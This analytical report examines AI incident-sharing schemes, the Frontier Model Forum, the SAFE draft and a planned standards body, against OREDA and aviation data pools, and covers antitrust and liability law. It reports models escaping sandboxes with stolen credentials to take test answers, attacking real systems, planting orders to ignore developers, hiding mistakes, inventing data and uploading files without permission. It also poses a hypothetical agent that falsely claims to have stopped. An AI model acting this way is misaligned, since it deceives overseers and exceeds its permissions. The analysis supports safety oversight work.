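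On 29 January 2025 a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 13 times a day, FlightGlobal reported. In 85 of those cases, about two a month, they came extremely close, according to Flying magazine.

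NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the data came from a voluntary safety reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time". In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the NTSB blames the FAA for failing to analyse the repeated encounters properly or act on them in time. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* also lists a lack of effective data sharing and analysis as a contributing factor. In that report, the NTSB asks the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them.

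A risk model's results depend heavily on how a near miss is defined. Comparing the one collision with all 15,214 encounters gives odds of about 1 in 15,000, but comparing it with the 85 closest gives 1 in 85. Even with the wider definition, the 90% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 3,200 to 1 in 300,000, because the estimate is based on a single collision.

Both estimates are probably also too high for other airports, because people examined Washington's encounters so closely only after a crash. Denver had frequent collision alarms for 18 years up to 2022 but no midair collision between airliners.

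## What AI developers share now and what has been proposed

AI developers already exchange some safety information, but nothing they have set up or described so far would show how often their systems fail. Six large companies share details of vulnerabilities and threats through the Frontier Model Forum. A wider group of technology companies has proposed a scheme for reporting incidents and near misses, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which was still a draft in September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not join that group and are planning their own standards body.

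### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum started in July 2023 with a mandate to create secure ways of sharing safety information. It then spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on what they could exchange and what legal protection they needed, according to its March 2025 *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

Six companies take part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They exchange three kinds of information:

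- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. One example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules.
- **Threats:** attempts to break into models or manipulate them, including who might be behind an attack and how it works.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

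A model breaking out of a test doesn't fit neatly into these categories. The closest is autonomy, which the Forum treats as a capability. Calculating a failure rate requires a count of how often the model broke out, not just evidence that it can.

Members may use what they receive for nine purposes: detecting threats, developing safer models, planning incident response, evaluating models, improving safeguards, conducting safety research, setting internal safety policies, monitoring, and finding flaws in their own systems. A developer could probably use shared data in an internal risk model under one of these purposes. The limits rule out commercial uses, whereas OREDA's members also use their pool to plan maintenance.

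The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Its public documents don't explain whether members can see who supplied an item, or what a company must do with shared material if it leaves. OREDA and ORX have both published rules for members that leave.

#### What the members exchanged

Before the agreement, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats, the Forum helped them notify researchers at the other firms.

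In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test datasets on dual-use prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that could help either a researcher or an attacker. In May, the Forum added that the first year had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member firms.

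These benefits are plausible. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, so a single report can be useful immediately. An engineer who needs a failure rate learns much less from one report of a stuck valve. The Forum's members can therefore gain a lot from sharing individual reports, even if they don't count incidents.

It is hard to judge how much they have gained, because the Forum does not report how many items were shared or describe any specific improvement. The Forum also has an interest in presenting its programme as a success.

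The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three documents on the agreement, from March 2025, February 2026 and May 2026. None of them mentions exposure, a common definition of failure or a minimum contribution. As far as these documents show, a member could read everything its rivals sent without contributing anything.

#### Near misses

The Forum distinguishes sharing from incident reporting, which it defines as formally notifying a government body of an event that meets set criteria. It argues that many near misses, false alarms and early warning signs won't meet those criteria, and that companies should generally share them voluntarily. If governments required reports on all of them, the volume could hide the serious cases.

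Aviation partly supports this view, since pilots and airlines voluntarily report many near misses. But airlines can calculate rates only because they also record ordinary flights, and the Forum's documents describe nothing similar for AI.

The Forum also warns that companies will interpret vague definitions differently, so their reports won't be comparable. The warning is about reports to governments, but it applies just as much to near misses that companies share with each other.

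Outside the Forum, organisations that receive reports of AI flaws already collect different information and classify harms in incompatible ways, according to MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. A researcher who reports a flaw to one developer gets no help in reporting it to another.

### Models that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had reached other companies' systems during tests.

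On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated, while the company was testing their hacking ability. The models used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take the test's answers from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). On 31 July Anthropic reported that three of its models had attacked targets during evaluations that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. One attack spread to a real cybersecurity company's infrastructure.

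A data pool would need a rule for deciding what had failed in these cases. In Anthropic's case, the test environment was wrongly connected and the models then attacked real targets. One developer might record this as an environment failure and another as a model failure. OREDA uses equipment boundaries to settle this kind of dispute, for example when a turbine stops the compressor it drives.

People familiar with these incidents disagree about the cause. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts think basic security controls could have prevented many of them. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed gaps in the company's controls as well as models that had improved faster than the company expected.

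A later case was even harder to classify. In September OpenAI confirmed its role in an incident in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools, such as a web browser) filled a German wiki. OpenAI had signed an EU code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the incident did not fit cleanly into either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The article also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks without disclosing it.

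#### Six incidents or 33?

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions into its own working summaries, including directions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- Models in training tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data.
- A model searched public code for leaked access keys, and made up earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures.
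- On two occasions, models uploaded files to public hosting services without asking the user.
- Models in separate training runs used an internal software store as a message board.
- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public hosting services, although their instructions allowed only local files.

OpenAI counted the 27 summaries as one incident and the two occasions of uploading as another. If it had counted each summary and each occasion separately, the total would have been at least 33. Either method could be reasonable, but developers can't combine their counts unless they all use the same one. Laycock's rules for ORX dealt with this problem by treating losses with a common cause as a single event.

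Even 33 would not give a rate, because Fried and Sabin's account omits the total number of summaries the model wrote. A reader can't tell whether 27 bad ones were 1 in 100 or 1 in 10 million.

The earliest of the six incidents happened in October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it. A pool of such incidents would therefore undercount those from the most recent months, as happens with bank losses.

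OpenAI now has a procedure that should shorten the delay. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. The company aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which will often involve other companies, can take longer. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership.

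OpenAI says it will favour disclosure even when it is unsure how much an incident matters. This should lead it to report more near misses, but the company still decides which incidents qualify. OREDA's members, by contrast, send their records to an outside project manager, who can at least ask about records that look odd. Chen said OpenAI was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards. The company wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators.

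### What SAFE would collect

The Open Secure AI Alliance launched on 27 July, six days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It had about two dozen founding members, including the software companies Adobe and Cloudflare, and grew to more than 120 organisations in a week. On 4 August it published the SAFE draft for comment through the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters.

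Under the draft, members would have to report three kinds of incident, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*:

- An AI system accesses or exploits another organisation's system without permission.
- An AI system breaches confidential information.
- An AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a member must report an AI system's attack on a real company even if the system believed the target was simulated. Both of the summer incidents began as tests, so an exception for such beliefs could have excluded some of the cases that prompted the proposal. The rule also lets companies count an event without first agreeing on what the model believed.

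The deadlines come from Axios and Cybersecurity Dive:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| 4 business days | Sends SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Gives an update on its remedies |

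The Forum has warned that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to know the root cause already. SAFE's timetable mostly avoids this problem because a first report is due within days and more detail is due later. The 30-day deadline is also subject to security, legal and investigative constraints, so a company that wanted to delay publication could probably find a reason.

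#### The flight recorder comparison

Members would have to preserve evidence from each incident, including the prompts, a trace of the agent's steps, its use of tools, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved.

SAFE's records could be easier to check than OREDA's. An OREDA record often depends on a mechanic's short note, whereas software can log an agent's actions as they happen for an investigator to review later.

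Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compared a model's harness to a flight recorder. The harness is the software that gives the model tools and carries out its requests. Boitano said SAFE followed the example of NASA's aviation reporting system, and that investigators in that system could use recorder data. But NASA's system relies on reports from individuals, and airlines pool their flight recordings in a separate system, ASIAS.

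ASIAS also covers ordinary flights, whereas SAFE would have members preserve logs only from incidents. Investigators could learn a great deal about each incident from these logs, but they couldn't work out how often such incidents happen.

Some companies already have the missing session counts. Software that Uber contributed to the alliance reconstructs what an agent did, and Uber runs it on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. A company with such a system could easily report its number of sessions along with its incidents. The Linux Foundation doesn't ask for that number in its outline of SAFE.

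#### Governance and trust

The draft recommends that SAFE operate neutrally, so that no single company or part of the industry controls its findings. Its governing body would represent groups with a stake in AI. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers".

SAFE would look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. Its reviews would cover the model, its safeguards and tools, the environment it runs in, monitoring, human operators and outside suppliers. It could also publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings. This is closer to what aviation safety teams do with ASIAS findings than to OREDA's tables of failure rates.

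Axios reports that SAFE has no formal safe harbour to protect companies that voluntarily disclose damaging details. American aviation's voluntary reporting programmes depend on the regulator's promise that, within limits, it won't use reports to punish. A private alliance can't make that promise on behalf of regulators or courts. Some members may be even more careful about what they send because government observers are present.

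The alliance hopes companies will take part anyway, because cybersecurity firms are used to sharing threat information. Julien Soriano, another Nvidia vice president, told Axios there had been "very little pushback". That is weak evidence that companies will take part, since Nvidia helped write the draft and no company had yet needed to file an embarrassing report under it. It is also easier for a company to report an attack by criminals than to admit that its own agent attacked someone.

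CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?*, a pilot's critique of the proposal, argues that the organisations that join early will shape SAFE's categories and working habits, and will benefit most from the evidence that builds up. It therefore calls for fair access to the pilot phase for companies in all the countries represented. The concern is credible because OREDA's early members shaped ISO 14224 and newcomers owe a late fee.

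The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments in September. A project at this stage could run into the same problem as PERD, in which American chemical companies agreed on careful definitions and then struggled to get members to send data.

### The developers outside SAFE

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance when it published the draft, so the two companies that disclosed the summer incidents would not have been required to report them to SAFE. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Forum, contributed software to the alliance.

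There is no public sign that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has joined SAFE since. SAFE could still learn about their models from other members. A bank that uses an OpenAI model could report what its agent did, and a victim such as Hugging Face could report an attack. OREDA similarly learns about manufacturers' equipment from the oil companies that use it. But the summer incidents began in the developers' own tests, and outsiders may never hear about a test that goes wrong but doesn't reach anyone else's systems.

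#### A standards body of their own

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the companies had been discussing safety for several weeks by then.

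Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. It is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

The plan does cover incident reporting. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) lists three kinds of standards the authority would set, for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, similarly describes rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. Neither article mentions a shared database.

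Reporting rules could still help a future pool by requiring all three companies to define escapes and count repeated events the same way, which would make their records much easier to combine. ISO 14224 sets common rules of this kind for oil and gas equipment but publishes no failure rates. Reporting rules for AI would help more if they also required developers to report how much they had used their models.

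The companies have not set out the body's enforcement powers or decided who can join, so it isn't clear who would have to follow the rules. According to 李, Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. US law requires most brokerage firms to belong to FINRA, and a government agency oversees it. A voluntary body would have less power than FINRA over a developer that preferred to stay out.

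Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December that the White House's AI task force had given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to do so. The companies also set January dates for standards on controlling models and for reviews by their boards.

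An auditor could play the same role for AI incident records that the project manager plays for OREDA, and perhaps do more. The project manager has trouble finding failures that nobody recorded, but an auditor with access to an AI developer's logs could search them for unreported incidents. It is not yet clear whether the new auditors will have that access, or whether they will look at incident records at all.

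### How the two arrangements compare with OREDA

| | OREDA | Frontier Model Forum | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | 5 or 6 energy companies that use the equipment | 6 companies that develop AI models | Developers, deployers, cloud and tool providers, researchers and others |
| What members owe | A fee and a minimum amount of data | No stated minimum | A report on every qualifying incident and certain near misses |
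| Who checks | The member, then an outside project manager | No stated check | SAFE analyses reports; members preserve logs |
| What users can count | Failures per hour in service | Nothing, from what the Forum has described | Reported incidents, but apparently not exposure |

The Forum is close to OREDA in size, but its members would have to pool failures of their own products, while oil companies mostly pool records of equipment that someone else made. The equivalent would be an OREDA made up of competing valve manufacturers. A developer that reports a failure of its own model has no supplier to share the blame, and its customers may well choose a model partly for its reliability.

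SAFE is closer to OREDA in this respect because deployers can join. If it kept the model's name in each record, as OREDA keeps the manufacturer's, customers could gather evidence about OpenAI's or Anthropic's models without either company's help. That might persuade the developers to join so that they could respond. It might also lead them to discourage customers from reporting.

A drawback of SAFE's wide membership is that, as in PERD, some members may have no failures of their own to report. Perhaps only a few dozen of the alliance's more than 120 organisations run agents on a large scale.

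As written, SAFE's rules would require more of members than OREDA's do. An OREDA member can meet its quota with data from its best-run sites, as Total largely did, while a SAFE member would have to report every qualifying incident wherever it happened. ORX has a similar rule, but its members' losses appear in audited accounts, whereas a SAFE member could miss an incident by not looking for it.

Suppose two members send SAFE no reports for a year. One ran 10 million agent tasks and searched every log for unauthorised access, while the other ran 50,000 tasks and searched no logs. If the first company's search would have caught any incident, and tasks are independent, its true incident rate is probably below about 3 in 10 million. The second company's lack of reports is almost no evidence about its rate. SAFE would have no records from either company, so it could not tell them apart. OREDA avoids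 this problem by requiring an inventory record for each compressor in a data set, including those that never fail.

The choice of reportable events also affects what SAFE could count. Of the six incidents OpenAI disclosed in September, the search for leaked keys would probably qualify if the model used a key to enter someone else's system. The two that involved uploads might qualify if the files were confidential. The other three happened inside OpenAI's own systems or training runs, so they would reach SAFE only if its definition of a near miss covered them. A risk analyst would therefore learn little from SAFE about how often models conceal their mistakes, even if every developer joined and followed its rules.

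## Antitrust law, liability and mandatory reporting

US antitrust law probably allows AI developers to pool failure statistics, but no statute or current guideline confirms this. A bill introduced in July 2026 would protect exchanges about the most serious risks, but not about ordinary reliability failures. Lawsuits may be a bigger worry, because a court can order a company to hand over records it shared in confidence. Incident-reporting laws matter less than developers might fear, since they apply to an incident whether or not a developer shares it with the pool.

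### How antitrust law treats shared information

The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most exchanges of information under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court held that even an exchange of prices is not automatically illegal.

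In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court considered a claim that oil companies had shared salary data to hold down pay. The court looked at how concentrated the market was and what the companies had exchanged. Current figures are more suspect than old ones, and figures for individual firms are more suspect than averages.

Sharing failure statistics is less likely to harm competition than sharing prices or release plans. A developer that knows a rival will raise its price next month can raise its own, and one that knows a rival won't release a new model before autumn has less reason to hurry. But if a developer learns that a rival's agents deleted the wrong file once in 2 million tasks last year, it can't easily use that to charge customers more.

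The exposure data are more sensitive, because the number of tasks each developer's agents performed is close to a sales figure. Monthly counts would show each company how fast its rivals were growing. A record about an unreleased model could also reveal that a launch was near.

An outside project manager could collect the counts and release only older, combined figures. US agencies once had a safe harbour for surveys of prices and wages in health care. An outside party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five firms had to contribute to each statistic, with none supplying more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew that policy in 2023, but it still shows what they once considered safe. Six AI developers could meet most of its conditions, although the largest might well account for more than 25% of all agent tasks.

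Combining the figures would also hide the differences between developers, but the project manager could calculate the mean and the spread and release only those.

### The withdrawn guidelines

In 2000 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024. According to the law firm Cadwalader, the agencies said the guidelines did not reflect later court decisions. Melissa Holyoak, an FTC commissioner who opposed the withdrawal, warned that it would leave businesses "grasping in the dark", according to another law firm, Pillsbury.

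The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance on 23 February 2026, and the FTC listed "information and data sharing" among the possible topics. The comment period ended in late May, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ, FTC Must Update Antitrust Guidelines to Uphold Sherman Act* (2026). The agencies were still working on the update in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in *The Prompt* (2026) what it should contain. They do not appear to have issued a replacement since. In September, a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether such collaborations were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

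Companies can still ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. They can also notify the agencies of a joint venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers ventures that collect and exchange research or production information. Courts must then judge the venture under the rule of reason, and a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages.

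Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that these routes are often unsuitable for AI because the reviews can take months and researchers may need to act before anyone has written a contract. That is a good objection when a company has just discovered an attack, but it is much weaker for a data pool, which needs a contract anyway and would take months to set up, as the Frontier Model Forum's agreement did. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

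### What the July 2026 bill would protect

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would create an antitrust exemption for work on six "covered" risks. These are the potential for AI to:

- be stolen, copied or weaponised by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security;
- substantially help someone develop or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
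- disrupt critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health;
- substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down;
- improve itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above;
- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of those four countries.

The bill would let companies exchange information about these risks in good faith. They could also agree to delay or limit a model's development or release if they first gave the Justice Department written notice. A data pool would need only the permission to exchange information, which requires no notice.

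The bill requires the exchange to have the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, though an "insubstantial part" of the exchange may serve other purposes. Valid purposes include identifying, evaluating and analysing a risk, so estimating how often models escape control should qualify.

A company that receives the information must use it for the same kind of purpose and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. An AI developer that used protected data to price a reliability guarantee would lose the exemption.

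If someone sues, the company must prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. Even then, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop an exchange that was likely to increase the covered risks overall. The exemption does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, market allocation or exchanges of "price or cost information". That last exclusion could be a problem for a pool that recorded what each incident cost, as ORX does for banks.

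The bill is not law. Its Senate sponsors, Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, first filed a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill on 13 July. The Senate ordered the amendment to "lie on the table", which leaves it available for later consideration (Congressional Record, 2026). They introduced the separate bill ten days later. In September, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. But AI companies were still asking for an exemption in October, and antitrust experts were debating in November whether they needed one.

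### Two exchanges tested against the bill

Suppose an AI agent is moving files inside a developer's own network when an engineer tells it to stop. The agent reports that it has stopped but copies its job to a second server and continues working there. The engineer notices 20 minutes later and shuts it down. Nobody is hurt and no files are lost. The developer sends a record of the incident to a data pool, along with the number of tasks its agents performed that month.

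This exchange probably falls within the bill. The fourth covered risk includes deceptive or evasive behaviour that reduces a developer's ability to stop its AI. The definition refers to "potential", so the near miss can count even though it caused no harm. A plaintiff might argue that a 20-minute delay did not reduce control "substantially", and the developer would have to show that the behaviour could have led to something worse.

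In the second exchange, an accounting agent enters one invoice in 5,000 twice. It stops when told to and hides nothing. Two developers compare their rates of duplicate invoices to find out whether a shared software tool is to blame. The bill doesn't cover this exchange because the error fits none of the six risks. That doesn't make the exchange illegal, but the developers would have to rely on the ordinary rule of reason.

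A general failure-data pool would contain both kinds of record. Suppose it received 1,000 records a year, of which 30 concerned loss of oversight. The bill doesn't specify whether a court should treat the whole pool as one action or each record as a separate action. If the pool were one action, the exemption would probably fail even for those 30 records, because the other 97% would serve other purposes. If each record were a separate action, the 30 could still be protected.

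Developers could avoid the problem by keeping two databases under separate agreements. This would protect the records of oversight failures but leave out many records of ordinary failures that a risk analyst would also want. For example, a model that invents missing earnings data, as one of OpenAI's did, may not be resisting anyone's control.

### Do developers need an exemption?

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. The most direct evidence is testimony by Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, quoted in Just Security. He said members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to detect distillation, in which one company trains its model on answers from another company's model, and "have not had a conversation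 about how to counter it".

This suggests that legal fears limit what the companies discuss. But the testimony concerned distillation, and a joint response to that could involve cutting off customers or limiting releases, which carries more antitrust risk than comparing failure rates. The same companies already share information about vulnerabilities under the Forum's agreement. Just Security also acknowledges that rivalry may keep them from cooperating. Its account comes from people at the Law Reform Institute, who have a stake in the outcome because the Institute advised the bill's sponsors.

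Supporters of the 2026 bill cite cybersecurity as a precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Agency guidance alone can't stop private plaintiffs or states from suing. In 2015 Congress passed an exemption, which became the model for the 2026 bill. According to Just Security, the 2015 law may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made the limits far clearer.

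The bill's supporters include Google and several AI safety groups. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said that companies would lose "the excuse for staying silent" (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). This is a good reason to remove the legal doubt even if the doubt is exaggerated. Another supporter, Gale Slater of the think tank American Compass, acknowledged that sharing between rivals can create competition risks but thought the bill's limits would keep them small (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026).

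Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance. One warned of a long history of industries setting "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another doubted that the law lets agencies accept less competition in exchange for more safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public.

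The Chamber asked about agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities, which are much harder to defend than a data pool. Experts who think existing law can handle those agreements would presumably see even less need to exempt the sharing of old failure counts. The engineers' case is also less of an obstacle here, because if a pool does not weaken competition, there is no harm to justify.

Other critics see the exemption as cover for collusion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a "ruse". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the Trump administration had described the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid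 'Moat-Digging'*).

These criticisms mainly concern a coordinated slowdown, but they partly apply to data pools too. Regular meetings give competitors a chance to discuss other things, and large developers could set reporting rules that small ones can't afford to follow. An outside manager, published rules and a lawyer at each meeting would reduce these risks without an antitrust exemption.

#### The September lawsuit

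On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged illegal agreement to slow AI development. The subscribers cite company leaders' public support for a slowdown as evidence of the agreement, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The suit does not concern the sharing of safety data.

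Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers antitrust law a possible obstacle to an agreed pause. A slowdown, unlike a data pool, would directly reduce what customers can buy, so a ruling against the companies would not show that data pools are illegal. But the case could still make lawyers more cautious about any meeting between the four companies, including one about incident definitions.

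### EU competition law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, and it applies to American companies when their agreements affect the EU market. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, sharing future prices or production plans is among the most serious kinds of exchange, while sharing old or combined data is usually safer. For data pools, the guidelines suggest that participants should generally see only their own information and the combined results. SPARTA, the wind-farm pool, already works this way, but OREDA does not.

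The EU had an exemption for insurers that compiled joint statistics on losses, but the Commission let it expire in 2017. Insurers must now judge for themselves whether their data exchanges comply with the general rules. An American exemption would not protect AI developers from Article 101, so an international pool would have to satisfy both American and EU law.

### Can a court demand the records?

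In US federal courts, each side can demand material from the other that is relevant to the case, proportionate to its needs and not legally privileged. Either side can also subpoena an outsider, such as a pool's project manager. A confidentiality agreement between developers does not override a court order. A judge can restrict who sees the records, but the other side's lawyers can still use them.

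If a hospital's AI agent deletes part of a patient's medication list and the patient sues the developer, the patient's lawyer could ask for the developer's records of similar deletions even if the developer had never joined a pool. Sharing those records with a pool therefore exposes less new information than it seems to.

Reporting a failure to the pool does create some new evidence, such as the severity class entered on the pool's form. The developer will also have received reports of similar failures at other companies. If it did nothing about them, the patient could argue that it had been warned.

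Anonymity gives limited protection, because a court could demand any list the project manager keeps linking codes to companies. Destroying the list would prevent that but make doubtful records harder to check. Developers should also keep their lawyers' analysis out of the pool, because sharing it with competitors could waive legal privilege, which protects the analysis but not the underlying facts.

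US courts have disagreed about whether aviation safety reports are privileged, even though regulators promise airlines limited protection. In 1997, a federal judge in Florida gave American Airlines' pilot reports a limited privilege in a case over a crash near Cali, Colombia. In 2008, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to do the same for Comair in a case over a crash in Lexington.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives hospitals clearer protection. The reports they prepare for registered patient safety organisations are generally privileged, but the original medical records are not. A similar rule for AI would protect the form sent to the pool while leaving the agent's logs available to an injured person. The July bill keeps notices about coordinated delays confidential but does not shield exchanged failure data from a subpoena.

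In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Such a law would give injured people a better chance of compensation, but it might discourage developers from sharing records unless Congress protected the shared copies.

### Could sharing trigger a duty to report?

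Three laws require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents to authorities. The EU's AI Act requires this for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

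| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; the EU's voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days for a first report |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred |

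SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. The fourth, which can be a near miss, is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The agent that pretended to stop might meet that definition. It deceived its developer outside a test, but the developer would have to decide whether copying a file job showed a higher risk of catastrophe. The incident would probably not count as serious under the EU Act, since it harmed nobody. The duplicate invoices would not normally be reportable under any of the three laws.

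Sending a record to a pool does not by itself create a duty to report under these laws, and a developer must report a qualifying incident whether or not it sends a record to the pool. But the record could show when the developer knew about the incident. If a developer sent the pool a report of a deceptive model on 1 March and told California on 1 April, it would have trouble arguing that it had met the 15-day deadline.

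Reading other companies' records could also trigger a developer's own duty to report. California requires a developer to report only incidents involving its own models, not a rival's. But if it searches its own logs after reading a rival's record and finds the same deception, the 15-day reporting period begins. A developer could avoid this by choosing not to look, which would be bad for safety and for the pool's data.

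The Frontier Model Forum's warning that sharing can trigger reporting duties is therefore partly right. Sharing makes incidents easier to discover and late reports easier to prove, but most near misses fall below the legal thresholds. A pool could also check each submission for a possible duty to report, so that developers noticed the deadline in time.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a congressional draft that could override California's and New York's laws. As enacted, California's SB 53 requires the state's emergency services office to publish anonymised, combined information about critical safety incidents every year from 2027. These summaries will lack exposure data, because developers don't have to report how much they used their models.

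## Whether an AI failure-data pool could supply risk parameters

A pool of AI failure data could supply some of the numbers a risk model needs, mainly the rates of failures that happen often enough to be counted. It could do little to help estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Much would depend on who ran the pool, because AI developers would be pooling data on a product they sell, whereas oil companies mostly pool data on equipment they buy.

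### What the risk models need

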